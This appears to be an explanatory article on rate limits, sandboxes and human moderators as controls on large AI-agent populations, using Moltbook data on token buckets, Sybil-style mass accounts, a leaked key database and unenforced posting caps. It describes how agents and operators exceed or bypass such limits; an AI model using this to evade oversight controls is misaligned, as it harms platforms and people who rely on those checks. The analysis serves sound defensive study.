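# Rate limits, sandboxes and human moderators as controls on large populations of AI agents

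## What are the three controls, and what changes with thousands of agents?

Rate limits, sandboxes and human moderators are three ways to control what large numbers of AI agents do. An agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that takes actions through tools with little human input. It can open a web page, run code or publish a post, then take in the result and act again. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for it, and one operator may run many agents. An agent population is many agents that run at the same time and can affect each other, even if nobody planned it that way.

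Engineers and forum administrators developed all three controls for people and ordinary programs, before there were AI agents. It is not obvious how well they work against thousands of agents.

### The controls one by one

A rate limit is a cap on how many actions of one kind an agent, account or operator may take in a given time. A cash machine that pays out at most 500 euros a day applies one, so a thief with a stolen card can still steal, but only slowly. Online services also use unusually high rates as an alarm. On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated protections took down the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which was organising demonstrations across the United States that day. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Finally Explains No Kings Suspension as AI Tool Triggers Bot Alarm*, Meta traced the alarm to a tool associated with the AI model Claude, which had read profiles and posts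 at roughly four times the normal rate. Meta called the suspension a mistake, and the page was back after about 90 minutes. The alarm had correctly detected a high rate, which is evidence of automation but not of harm.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and services an agent can reach. Phones run every app in one, so a flashlight app cannot open the banking app's data. For agents, the most important boundary is usually between the sandbox and a production system, which is a live system that real users or a business depend on. An agent that wipes a production database can destroy customers' orders, while wiping a test copy loses someone an afternoon of work.

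A human moderator is a person who can approve, remove or block what agents post, or suspend their accounts. The volunteer who deletes scam adverts from a neighbourhood Facebook group does this job. Software can delete posts too, so a platform can have plenty of moderation with hardly any human moderators, as Moltbook did in its first weeks.

### Populations that interact, and populations that should not

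The three controls serve rather different purposes depending on whether the agents are meant to interact. Some populations exist for interaction, such as the agents on a forum, while others consist of runs that the operator wants to keep separate. For example, a company testing a new model may run thousands of copies in parallel on the same tasks, and each result is valid only if no copy had help from another.

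| Control | Agent forum | Parallel test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps how much each account can put in front of the others | Caps how much one run can do to any service it reaches before somebody notices |
| Sandbox | Shields the operator's files and accounts if the agent acts on something harmful it read; cannot separate the agents without closing the forum | Keeps the runs apart and away from production systems; carries most of the weight |
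| Human moderator | Removes posts and suspends accounts | Has no posts to remove; a person has to watch logs and stop runs instead |

The difference is in the role of shared channels, which are anything one agent can write and another can read, including files, caches and public web pages. A forum exists to provide a shared channel, so problems come from what agents post there. Parallel test runs shouldn't share any channel, but a common cache or a forgotten folder is enough to create one, often without anyone knowing. Several AI companies had containment failures in 2026.

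### Moltbook

Much of the public evidence on large interacting populations of AI agents comes from one website, Moltbook. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents post and humans watch (Huamani 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Associated Press). It copies the layout of the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called "submolts".

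Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI hired in February 2026. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer. According to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), it can read and manage files there directly and connect to messaging apps. It uses an outside language model from a family such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Operators shape their agent with a few text files, and according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), those files stay on the operator's side, where Moltbook can't access them. The platform therefore receives a post without the instructions that produced it.

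Joining Moltbook takes a minute or two of a person's time. According to the front page at launch, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the operator sends the agent a link to the sign-up instructions, the agent registers and returns a claim link, and the operator posts on X to prove ownership. The agent registers with a single automated request and no login, and the operator confirms afterwards with an email address and the post on X.

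After that, an agent stays active through its heartbeat, the scheduled moment at which it wakes and works through its list of recurring tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's scheduler fires every 30 minutes by default. Moltbook's sign-up file contains a line for the agent to add to its task list, which tells it to fetch the file heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it if 30 minutes have passed since the last check. The agent then follows the file's steps, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Files like this, which a platform publishes for agents to fetch and follow, are called instruction files, and they give the platform an unusual degree of control. Whoever edits heartbeat.md changes what agents all over the world do at their next heartbeat, without needing to ask their operators.

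Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. The site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents in its second week, but researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, who had looked into its database, found only about 17,000 human owners. On 1 October 2026 the total was 2.92 million, of which Moltbook listed 214,000 (7.3%) as verified and tied to a human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October and found that only 184,909 agents had ever written anything, about 6% of October's registered total. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and have since fallen by more than 90%. The site still receives roughly 10,000 posts a day, but a few accounts write most of them. In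 Exame's sample from June to September, ten accounts produced 52% of the posts, compared with 6% for the ten busiest in the viral phase. The count of active agents is the sensible one to use for most purposes here, because the registered total mainly reflects how easy it is to register.

At launch, Schlicht let his own bot, Clawd Clawderberg, run most of the site. It welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and banned accounts, and he told NBC News that he did none of this himself, according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that the site's database was open to the public and contained 1.5 million agents' access keys, so anyone could post as any agent, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Moltbook went offline for a while, closed the hole and reset every key. This makes those first days hard to research, because nobody can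 be sure which posts came from agents.

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Within days the site had new terms of service, which included a minimum age of 13, according to Digital Today. Gizmodo quotes a clause that makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do, which is a fair legal definition of an operator. As of early October 2026, Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership.

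### What scale changes

Start with rare failures. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and suppose the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the next. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.9999. The chance that all of *n* runs go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

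P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

This gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. On Moltbook's default schedule, an agent has 48 heartbeats a day. If each heartbeat counts as a run, the operator of one agent would wait about seven months on average for the first failure, and might well conclude that the agent was safe. A thousand such agents together complete 10,000 heartbeats in about five hours.

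The independence assumption is doubtful, though. Agents that run on the same model have the same weaknesses. On Moltbook they also fetch the same instruction file and read much the same feed, so whatever makes one of them fail is likely to make others fail at about the same time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 10,000 runs come in 100 batches of 100, and all the runs in a batch meet the same input and react identically. The average is still one failure per 10,000 runs, but the chance of seeing any failure drops from 63% to about 1%, and any failure comes as 100 at once. That is worse for nearly everyone who has to respond, because a moderator can plan for a few failures at a time but may mistake a long quiet period for safety.

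Real populations lie somewhere between those two pictures. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) measured week by week how similar the output of 30,076 regularly active Moltbook agents was. Individual agents grew more repetitive and slightly more like each other, although a minority stayed distinctive. Mixing models from different companies also helps less than one might hope. The same paper cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that the answers of different language models resembled each other far more than the answers of different people did, and Jiang and colleagues, who found the same pattern across more than 70 models. Similar text is only indirect evidence of similar errors, since two agents can write alike and still fail at different tasks, but these findings do make it a poor default to assume that agents' errors are fully independent.

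Agents also act faster than human moderators can react. The median Moltbook post that drew a comment got its first one after 55 seconds, by the count of Zerhoudi and colleagues, and on the busiest day agents wrote 2.2 million comments, or about 25 a second. The useful measure is the response delay, the time between a harmful action and the moment someone stops its effects. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documented a spam wave, mostly posts for minting (creating) cryptocurrency tokens, that peaked on 9 February with 57,113 posts in one day. At that rate, about 40 a minute, a moderator who stepped in after an hour would have found some 2,400 new posts. The platform eventually deleted 89% of that day's posts. Chen and colleagues took snapshots on 9 and 16 February, with none in between, so the clean-up could have taken up to a week.

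Finally, accounts take almost no effort to create. Opening a hundred accounts on an ordinary website is tedious for a person, which deters much of the abuse. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed one agent to register a million Moltbook users. Even without such mass registrations, Wiz's figures work out to an average of 88 registered agents per owner. Suspending an account has little effect on an operator who can replace it with one automated request, and a cap on each account gives the average owner 88 times the allowance that the rule appears to grant.

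### Four tests for a control

Since a control can look strict on paper and do very little, four questions are worth putting to each one.

1. *What quantity does it bound?* A rate limit bounds the number of actions in a given time and leaves the harm in each action untouched: a stolen password does its damage in one post. A sandbox bounds what an agent can reach. A moderator bounds how long a harmful post stays up, provided that somebody sees it.
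2. *Does the bound bind in practice?* A cap that no agent comes near changes nothing, and neither does one that the platform fails to enforce. Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, which allows 48 a day, yet Exame found an account that averaged 410. The magazine could not establish whether that account had an exemption or whether the limit had simply stopped working.
3. *How long does it last?* A boundary that holds in launch week can lapse with a software update or a change of owner, and a more capable model may get past a sandbox that held its predecessor. A single successful test therefore has a short shelf life.
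4. *What useful work does it cost?* One post per half hour is no burden for an agent that wakes every half hour, but it cripples one whose job is to answer questions as they come in. A sandbox without network access also blocks the download of software that a legitimate task needs. Harmless agents pay these costs along with the harmful ones, and they pay every day, including all the days on which nothing would have gone wrong.

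## How does a rate limit work, and whom should it count?

A common form of rate limit is the token bucket. Every agent gets an imaginary bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and starts full. Each action uses up one token, new tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full again, and the server refuses any action that finds the bucket empty. (The tokens are only a counter. They have nothing to do with cryptocurrency tokens, or with the word fragments that language models process, which unfortunately go by the same name.)

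During a period *t*, an agent can spend whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, plus whatever arrived in the meantime, which is at most *rt*. That gives a bound for one agent and, by multiplication, for a population of *N*:

actions by one agent in time t ≤ b + rt

actions by N agents in time t ≤ N(b + rt)

Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its toolkit for controlling agents, gives an untrusted agent a bucket of 10 tokens and a refill of 5 per second. The agent can make 15 requests in its first second and 310 in its first minute. The bucket size mainly affects short bursts, while the refill rate determines nearly all of the total over longer periods, since the initial 10 tokens account for only 10 of the 18,010 requests possible in an hour. A thousand such agents can make 310,000 requests in the first minute without any of them exceeding its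 own limit.

The toolkit handles the factor *N* with a second bucket that the whole population shares. In the tutorial's example, each agent may make 10 requests a second with a bucket of 20, the population may make 100 a second with a bucket of 200, and a request needs a token from both. A thousand agents can then make at most 6,200 requests in total in the first minute, compared with 620,000 if they had only their own buckets. This cap holds however many agents there are, and the server doesn't need to identify them. But one operator with many agents can empty the shared bucket for everybody else.

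### Windows and simultaneous agents

A fixed window is simpler than a bucket. The server counts actions, refuses any beyond the limit, and sets the counter back to zero at a fixed time. Its weak point is the reset, because an agent can use one full allowance just before it and another just after. Moltbook's files allow 100 comments a day with a 20-second wait between them, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent can therefore use up its daily allowance in 33 minutes. If the count resets at midnight, an agent that starts at 23:25 can post 200 comments by about 00:33.

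A sliding window counts the actions in the past 24 hours, so no 24-hour stretch can contain more than 100 comments. The server has to store the time of every recent action instead of a single count, which is a modest amount of extra data for a forum. The agent can still write its 100 comments in one burst, so the 20-second wait is a useful addition.

A cap on simultaneous agents limits how many run at once, but not how fast each one acts. If at most *M* agents run and each action takes *s* seconds, the population completes at most *M/s* actions per second. With 100 agents and 10 seconds per action, that is 10 actions per second. If a new model needs only one second per action, the same cap allows 100, so the cap becomes less strict as models get faster. Enforcing it also requires control of the machines the agents run on, so a company can cap its own test runs but a forum can't cap its visitors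 this way.

### What to count

| Unit | What a cap on it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a server | Load on the server | Whether the request reads a page or deletes one |
| Posts and comments | How much an account puts in front of others | Votes, private messages, and the content of each post |
| Tool calls | How often an agent acts through other programs | How much one call does: a single call can start a script that runs for hours |
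| Text tokens | Computing work, and roughly the bill | Short commands with large effects |
| Money | Financial loss | Everything that is free |
| New contacts | How many strangers an agent can reach | Repeated harm to the same few contacts |

None of these units measures harm. A designer can get a little closer by making more dangerous requests use more tokens, which Microsoft's limiter allows. A deletion could use 50 tokens and a read one. But somebody has to set those numbers beforehand, which requires knowing which actions are dangerous, and a designer who knew that with any confidence would probably block the worst of them outright.

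### Written limits and enforced limits

A limit that the server enforces applies to every request, even from agents that don't know about it. Microsoft's version responds to an excess request by returning the standard error "Too Many Requests" and the number of seconds to wait. A limit in an instruction file works only if the agent fetches the file and complies. That may work well for an ordinary OpenClaw agent, but not for a script that sends posts straight to the server without opening the file.

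Moltbook appears to have both kinds of limit. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026), which uses two months of the site's data, reports a limit of about 100 requests a minute on the site's programming interface. That allows about 144,000 requests a day, so it protects the server but does little to restrict how much an account posts. Moltbook's published rules set much tighter limits on posts and comments, but it is less clear how consistently the server enforces them.

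Some accounts certainly exceeded them. One post every half hour and 100 comments a day make 148 actions a day, or 5,920 in the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. The busiest of the accounts that were still active at the end had performed 58,995, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Some of this may date from before 31 January, when the comment limit first appeared in the files, but hardly a factor of ten. Ayan's most prolific poster wrote 10,235 posts in 61 days, against an allowance of 2,928. Either the server did not enforce the limits on these accounts or Moltbook had exempted them, the same two possibilities as with Exame's account that averaged 410 posts a day. (What the limits did to ordinary agents is a separate matter, and the evidence there is better.)

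### The bound on Moltbook

Suppose now that every agent obeys. The comment limit is well documented, because Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files. Their list of changes has no entry for a limit on posts, so the figure of one per half hour has weaker support. For *N*, they found 120,811 agents that had posted at least once by 9 March. Multiplying gives:

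120,811 × 48 ≈ 5.8 million posts a day

120,811 × 100 ≈ 12.1 million comments a day

Actual volumes stayed well below the bound. Ayan's highest daily counts are 371,221 posts on 9 February (6% of the bound) and 4.4 million comments on 5 February (36%). Zerhoudi and colleagues have lower peaks, 148,897 posts and 2.2 million comments, and neither dataset is complete. Ayan's figure for 9 February is more than six times the 57,113 posts that Chen and colleagues had for that date. They took their first snapshot that day, so they may have caught only part of it. The spam wave probably ran at about 260 posts a minute, rather than the 40 implied by their count.

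The 120,811 authors were not all active at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw at most 33,790 in one day. With that as *N*, the bound falls to 1.6 million posts and 3.4 million comments, which is below the 4.4 million comments of Ayan's record day. Writing that many within the rules would take at least 44,000 agents, even if each used its full allowance of 100. Either many more agents were active than their crawl recorded, or some wrote far more than 100 comments. I suspect both. Ayan counts 73,750 agents that made their first post on 9 February, more than twice the peak that Zerhoudi and colleagues found for all active agents.

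If *N* is the registered total, which Chen and colleagues give as over 2.8 million, the bound is 134 million posts a day, about 60 times everything Ayan collected in two months. The choice of *N* makes no practical difference for posts, because the limit is too loose to restrain the population at any of these values, though it can restrain one very busy account. The site's total output depends on the number of accounts and the instructions in their heartbeats.

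### Many accounts, one operator

So far *N* was a fact about the site, but an operator can also choose it. Suppose an account costs *k* to open and is allowed *L* actions a day. A budget *B* buys *B/k* accounts, and therefore:

actions per day = L × B/k = LB/k

Moltbook limits each account to 48 posts a day. If accounts cost 5 euros each, an operator with 100 euros can buy 20 and make 960 posts a day. At one cent each, the same budget buys 10,000 accounts and allows 480,000 posts a day, more than the whole site produced on its busiest day. The platform can halve that number by halving the limit per account, *L*, or by doubling the price of an account, *k*. Halving *L* hurts every honest agent that posts regularly, while raising the price from one cent to two makes no practical difference to someone who wants only one account. This is the main argument for raising the cost of accounts before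 tightening the limit on each.

Moltbook added a rule that reduces *L* for newcomers. Since 8 February its files have set a limit of 3 posts and 20 comments for an agent's first 24 hours. In the example, the 10,000 cheap accounts could publish 30,000 posts on the first day and 480,000 on the second. The rule delays the higher volume by a day, which is valuable if somebody uses that day to look at the new accounts.

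The formula also assumes a fixed budget, which fails when posts earn money. Ayan found that 62.8% of Moltbook's posts were short machine-readable transactions rather than conversation. Most were claims on newly minted cryptocurrency tokens, under a scheme that outside developers had brought to the site, and operators could convert these claims into tokens on a public blockchain. If an account's posts earn more than *k*, it pays for itself and for the next one, so no budget limits the total. On 9 February, 96% of posts were such transactions, and many of that day's 73,750 new authors probably existed to post them.

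Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, a term that goes back to a 2002 paper by John Douceur. Besides increasing volume, the attack can be used for false consensus, manipulated reputation scores and collusion, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which adds that it works on any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) studied the attack in systems where members pay each other for favours in an artificial currency. In that model, each false identity is as likely to get paid work as a real member, so members with only one identity get less. As more people cheat, honest members lose more work, which gives them a growing reason to cheat too.

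In reputation systems, as with LB/k, a correct bound on each identity does not control the total. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain, in which a new identity starts with a minimal weight and earns more through contributions that others review. The paper proves that *m* identities add at most on the order of *m* times the minimal weight. It concedes that this bound gives little protection when the participants are agents, because an operator can create thousands of identities at almost no cost, and a large enough *m* outweighs the established members.

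### How many agents does an operator have?

The average of 88 agents per owner in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* is a poor guide to how many a typical owner has, because bulk registrations like Gal Nagli's may make up much of the total.

Studies of agents that actually posted found a very different pattern. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified 106,916 X handles attached to agents, and all but eight had exactly one agent. They conclude that there are no bot farms on Moltbook, but I don't think this follows. X accounts are also free, and 71.1% of these handles had neither a profile picture nor a description. The data are consistent with a hundred thousand hobbyists running one agent each, but also with far fewer people opening a new handle for every agent.

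Other signals suggest that some operators run many agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in an early sample of 405,707, or some 32,000 comments each in less than two weeks, with gaps of about 12 seconds that suggested coordination. Li also found that 31% of the 22,020 agents in the sample belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name, such as a name followed by 1, 2 and 3, and that 30.9% of the owners' X accounts had no followers. Shared base names don't prove that agents have the same operator, since one of the largest groups is built on the word "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently.

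*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts under different names, accounts active in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names, and agents that comment on their own posts. It found at least one of these in 3,734 of 27,270 agents, or 13.7%. This figure could be too high, because commenting on one's own post is normal behaviour on a forum and accounts for up to 1,183 of the agents. It could also be too low, because a careful operator would leave none of these traces. Nobody outside Moltbook knows how many operators there are, and Moltbook may not know either.

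Li also writes that Moltbook had no rate limits to stop a single operator from posting thousands of times a minute. This can be true despite the documented limits, mainly because those limits apply to each agent, and an operator could run hundreds of agents from one human account. Timing also explains part of the difference, since Li describes the site before its shutdown at the start of February, and the comment limit had only appeared on 31 January. At one post per half hour, a thousand posts a minute would take 30,000 agents, but registration had no rate limit, and by Wiz's account anyone could have registered millions. A thousand comments a minute would take only 334 agents at three a minute each, though they would use up their daily allowance after half an hour.

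### The open database

In Moltbook's first days, outsiders could read and change the site's database without an account, because a configuration error had left it open. Wiz found the agents' access keys there, along with about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained access keys for unrelated services. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the problem independently, and 404 Media reported it.

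Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last security hole was closed at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The repairs took several rounds. After the first, outsiders could no longer read the sensitive tables but could still change public posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. The shutdown that followed lasted about 44 hours.

The episode matters for rate limits because every per-account limit relies on the account's owner being the one who uses it. Someone with the keys to all 1.5 million agents could use each one's allowance of 48 posts a day, for a total of 72 million. Someone who can write directly to the database bypasses any limit in the software in front of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a milder version, in which an attacker compromises other people's agents and uses them. Those agents have different, real owners, so a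 rule that counts owners would not detect the attack.

### Counting operators instead

The natural fix is to give each operator one quota that all of their agents share. Adding an agent then doesn't increase the operator's allowance, and the bound becomes the number of operators times (b + rt). Moltbook could do this now by counting per X handle, but that would change almost nothing if nearly every handle has one agent, as Zerhoudi and colleagues found. How well a quota per operator works depends on how reliably the platform can identify each agent's operator.

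Giving every agent an identity does not solve this by itself. In Microsoft's toolkit, each request carries the agent's identifier in its header, and the limiter uses it to pick the bucket. Because the sender fills in the header, something has to check the identifier, typically with a cryptographic signature. A signature can prove that two requests come from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys belong to different people, and an agent could register several times with the identity system. Microsoft's design usefully counts all requests without an identifier as coming from a single agent called "anonymous". They share one bucket, so an agent gains nothing by splitting into several anonymous ones. A forum could treat all accounts without a known operator the same way.

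*Manipulating Scrip Systems* argues that it is effectively impossible to stop people from holding several identities unless the system ties each one to something in the real world, such as a credit card. Such verification raises *k* from nearly nothing to the price of another person's identity. Some people will rent or steal one, so some false operators will remain, but creating 10,000 of them would take serious effort. By October, Moltbook listed 7.3% of its registered agents as verified. If verification means a claim through X, it ties the agent to an X account, which is a much weaker link to the real world than a credit card.

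Fees raise *k* directly. A deposit does the same with less harm to honest operators, who get it back. But an abuser loses the deposit only if the platform notices the abuse. With a deposit of 5 euros and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost of a bad account is 50 cents, and a spammer whose posts earn more than that will carry on.

*Deliberative Curation* also mentions a limit on creating identities. If Moltbook had admitted at most 5,000 new agents a day, the 73,750 first-time posters of 9 February would have taken about 15 days to join. Like the shared bucket, this limit works without knowing who anyone is, and it has the same drawback, because honest newcomers would have had to wait too.

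The remaining option is to let people open accounts freely and look for groups that act together. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, built a dataset for this from 30 days of Moltbook activity, covering 11,874 agents and the times of their posts, comments and votes. Their method records a coordination episode whenever at least five different agents comment or vote on the same item within ten minutes. It then links agents that take part in the same episodes to reveal accounts that repeatedly act together. They found 5,479 episodes on posts, averaging about nine agents and four minutes each. Posts with these episodes got 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts from the same community and time, and appeared 243% more often in feeds.

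These numbers need a lot of caution. A post that five agents commented on within ten minutes already has some early engagement, so part of the 506% comes from how the posts were selected. Five agents commenting within ten minutes is also not very suspicious on a site where thousands wake every half hour and read much the same feed. The paper based its labels on Moltbook's own spam flags, with no human check, and describes them as weak and possibly wrong in both directions. Ownership data can also mislead a naive detector. One X handle had 2,328 agents, while the next largest had four, but that handle belongs to the site's founder, and the paper attributes the number to maintenance and testing. The increases shrink to 365% and 105% when accounts linked to the system are excluded.

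Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend treating coordination as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as proof of bad intent. That seems right to me, especially because agents on the same model tend to write alike even when they have different operators. Duplicate accounts can also be innocent. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that registered a second account because it had forgotten the first after its software compressed its memory to save space.

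### Privacy and access

The most serious objection to verified identity is that platforms leak data. Moltbook exposed the email addresses of its agents' owners within days of opening. If it had collected their passports, it would presumably have exposed those too. Some operators also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example because their agent criticizes an employer or a government.

A platform can enforce a rate limit without knowing operators' names, as long as it can tell whether two agents have the same operator. A separate organisation could check a person's documents once and give them a different pseudonym for each platform, which they would always use there. Cryptographers have worked on such anonymous credentials for decades. The platform would then have no identity documents to lose. This only partly removes the privacy risk, because the organisation that checks the documents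 becomes a very attractive target for attackers, and operators have to trust it not to keep a list of who has which pseudonym.

Every increase in *k* restricts access most for people with little money or no identity documents. A deposit of 5 euros is trivial for a company but an obstacle for a student in a poor country, and a credit card requirement excludes much of the world. Platforms can soften this by giving unverified accounts a small allowance and asking for a deposit or proof of identity only above it. Unverified accounts have to draw that allowance from a shared bucket, because if each had its own, an operator with 10,000 accounts would get 10,000 allowances.

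Companies complain instead that quotas are too small. A firm that runs 500 agents for 500 customers would reach a quota meant for one hobbyist within hours. It can reasonably ask for a larger one. Such a firm can also easily identify itself and pay a deposit, so the platform gives up little by agreeing.

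## Did rate limits change what agents did on Moltbook?

Moltbook changed its instruction files at least six times in its first five weeks, and comparing what agents did before and after each change provides a crude experiment. Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau did this with 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. They conclude that hard constraints, such as rate limits and content filters, work, while soft guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, does not. Their data are valuable but fall well short of supporting that conclusion.

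The dates of the changes come from 41 copies of the files in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages: 27 of skill.md, the sign-up file; 12 of heartbeat.md, a checklist; and only 2 of rules.md, which contains the limits for newcomers. Each copy shows when the file was saved, but Moltbook may have edited it days earlier.

| Change in the files | Main result, before → after | What else happened in the same days |
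|---|---|---|
| 31 January: at most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | An outage of about 44 hours, a reset of all access keys, and the comment peak of 4–6 February |
| 5 February: heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median wait for a first comment 36.2 → 51.2 seconds; posts with any comment 90.1% → 32.0% | The outage before; the comment peak and a flood of token-minting posts after |
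| 8 February: caps for an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions 32.91 → 3.96 per new agent | The comment peak before; the minting flood after |
| 14 February: ban on crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there 24,055 → 4,167 a day | A posting surge on 11–12 February, before the ban |
| 25 February: verification puzzles | Posts 12,176 → 31,629 a day; share flagged as spam 8.3% → 15.6% | Looser rules on following other agents |
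| About 1 March: redesigned heartbeat | Posts 33,868 → 17,616 a day | The surge that followed 25 February, before the redesign |

There was no control group, because Moltbook published each new file for everyone at once. Each comparison also shares days with the next, because it covers the seven days before and after a change (only four days after the last change), and consecutive changes came 3 to 11 days apart.

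The outage alone may have changed what agents posted considerably. Operators had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and *The Moltbook Illusion* suggests that those with something to sell did so fastest. It found that the share of promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the outage to 28.0% in the days after the restart, while casual social posts fell by 59.8%. Any rule that came into force that week would have appeared to make the forum more commercial, even if the rule itself had no effect.

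### The comment limit and the faster heartbeat

Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that the comment limit had an effect, but that the many new agents after 5 February hid it. A simpler explanation is that the limit was too high to affect ordinary agents, as the aggregate bound suggests, and was not enforced on the most extreme ones. *The Moltbook Illusion* counts 118,199 comments from four accounts on 5 February, five days after the limit appeared in the files. The limit allowed them 100 each, or 400 in total. The four accounts nearly stopped commenting after that day, which the paper attributes to an intervention by the platform.

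*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account similarly exceeded the posting limit, with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about 426 a day.

The new heartbeat loosened a limit by raising each agent's scheduled visits from 6 a day to 48, but the median wait for a post's first comment went up, although the paper's text describes agents as responding faster. The interval between visits probably never affected this wait much. If 10,000 agents wake every four hours at different times, one wakes every 1.4 seconds on average, so a new post has potential readers almost immediately under either schedule.

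The mix of posts can also explain why the share with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Ayan found that only 8.2% of token-minting and similar transaction posts ever received a comment. If ordinary posts kept their rate of 90.1%, the overall share would fall to 32.0% when transactions made up 71% of posts, and on 9 February they made up 96%. The drop therefore doesn't require any change in how agents treated ordinary posts.

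It is also unclear how many agents adopted the new schedule. *The Moltbook Illusion* measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. It classed agents with a result above 1.0 as human-influenced, which covered 54.8% of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to measure. But its data run from 27 January to 10 February, a period that includes the change of heartbeat. An agent that followed the platform's instructions exactly, posting every four hours for six days and then every 30 minutes for six days, would score 1.24 and be classed as human-influenced.

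### The caps on newcomers

The study's most impressive result is for new agents, and it looks like a direct effect of a rate limit. Besides the limits of 3 posts and 20 comments in the first 24 hours, the rules of 8 February allowed a newcomer only one new community. New agents' average first-day actions fell by 88%, and the average number of communities they were active in fell from 1.42 to 1.04.

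Nearly all of the fall was in comments. First-day posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, which leaves about 29 comments per new agent before the caps and 0.4 after. A cap of 20 comments seems unlikely to explain an average of 0.4, though it could if a tiny minority of newcomers had written nearly all the comments. Such accounts can noticeably raise averages on Moltbook. For example, an account called ClaudeOpenBot wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on 5 February. If that was its first day, it alone added 0.34 to the average for all 24,478 new agents in the "before" week. A median would be less affected by such accounts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report only means.

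Comments across the whole site fell from a peak of 2.2 million a day to below 10,000 within about a week. The caps did not apply to agents older than 24 hours, so they cannot have caused most of that drop.

The newcomers were also different. The 73,750 agents that first posted on 9 February arrived one day after the caps and in the middle of the minting flood. By Ayan's count, 63.7% of the agents that posted over two months posted only transactions. An agent that exists to claim tokens has no reason to comment or to visit several communities, so a wave of such agents would produce the same low averages even without caps.

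The posts create a further difficulty, because 3.57 is more than 3. If every newcomer had respected the cap, the average could not have exceeded it. With 68,629 new agents in the "after" week, the excess comes to at least 39,000 posts. There may be an innocent explanation. If the study dates an agent from its first post, an account that registered in January and started posting in February would count as new in the data but not under Moltbook's rule. The server may also have applied a different limit. Implexa's *cp8 moltbook*, an undated copy of the instruction file on another company's website, allows new agents one post every two hours, which would permit 12 a day. (It also has 50 comments a day instead of 100, so it probably comes from another period.)

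The caps may well have restrained some newcomers, but the 88% is not a measurement of how much.

### The ban on crypto promotion

On 14 February, a sentence appeared in skill.md: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Moltbook's main community is m/general, with 63.4% of all posts in the study. Crypto posts there fell by 83%. Zerhoudi and colleagues call the sentence a content filter.

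The share of crypto posts tells a different story, since it only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Dividing the number of crypto posts by their share gives the community's approximate total:

before: 24,055 / 0.405 ≈ 59,400 posts a day

after: 4,167 / 0.357 ≈ 11,700 posts a day

Non-crypto posts, which the ban did not cover, fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day before the ban to 7,500 after it. Crypto posts fell by only slightly more. If they had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. Only that difference of about 940 posts a day can be attributed to the ban, and it is about 5% of the total fall in crypto posts.

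Volume fell mostly because the week before the ban included the site-wide surge of 11–12 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention that lower total volume limited the change in the share, but still list the 83% among the successes of hard constraints. In Ayan's data, minting slowed sharply across the site after mid-February, including in communities that the ban did not cover. Each token also has a fixed maximum supply, so a rush to mint one can end because none are left.

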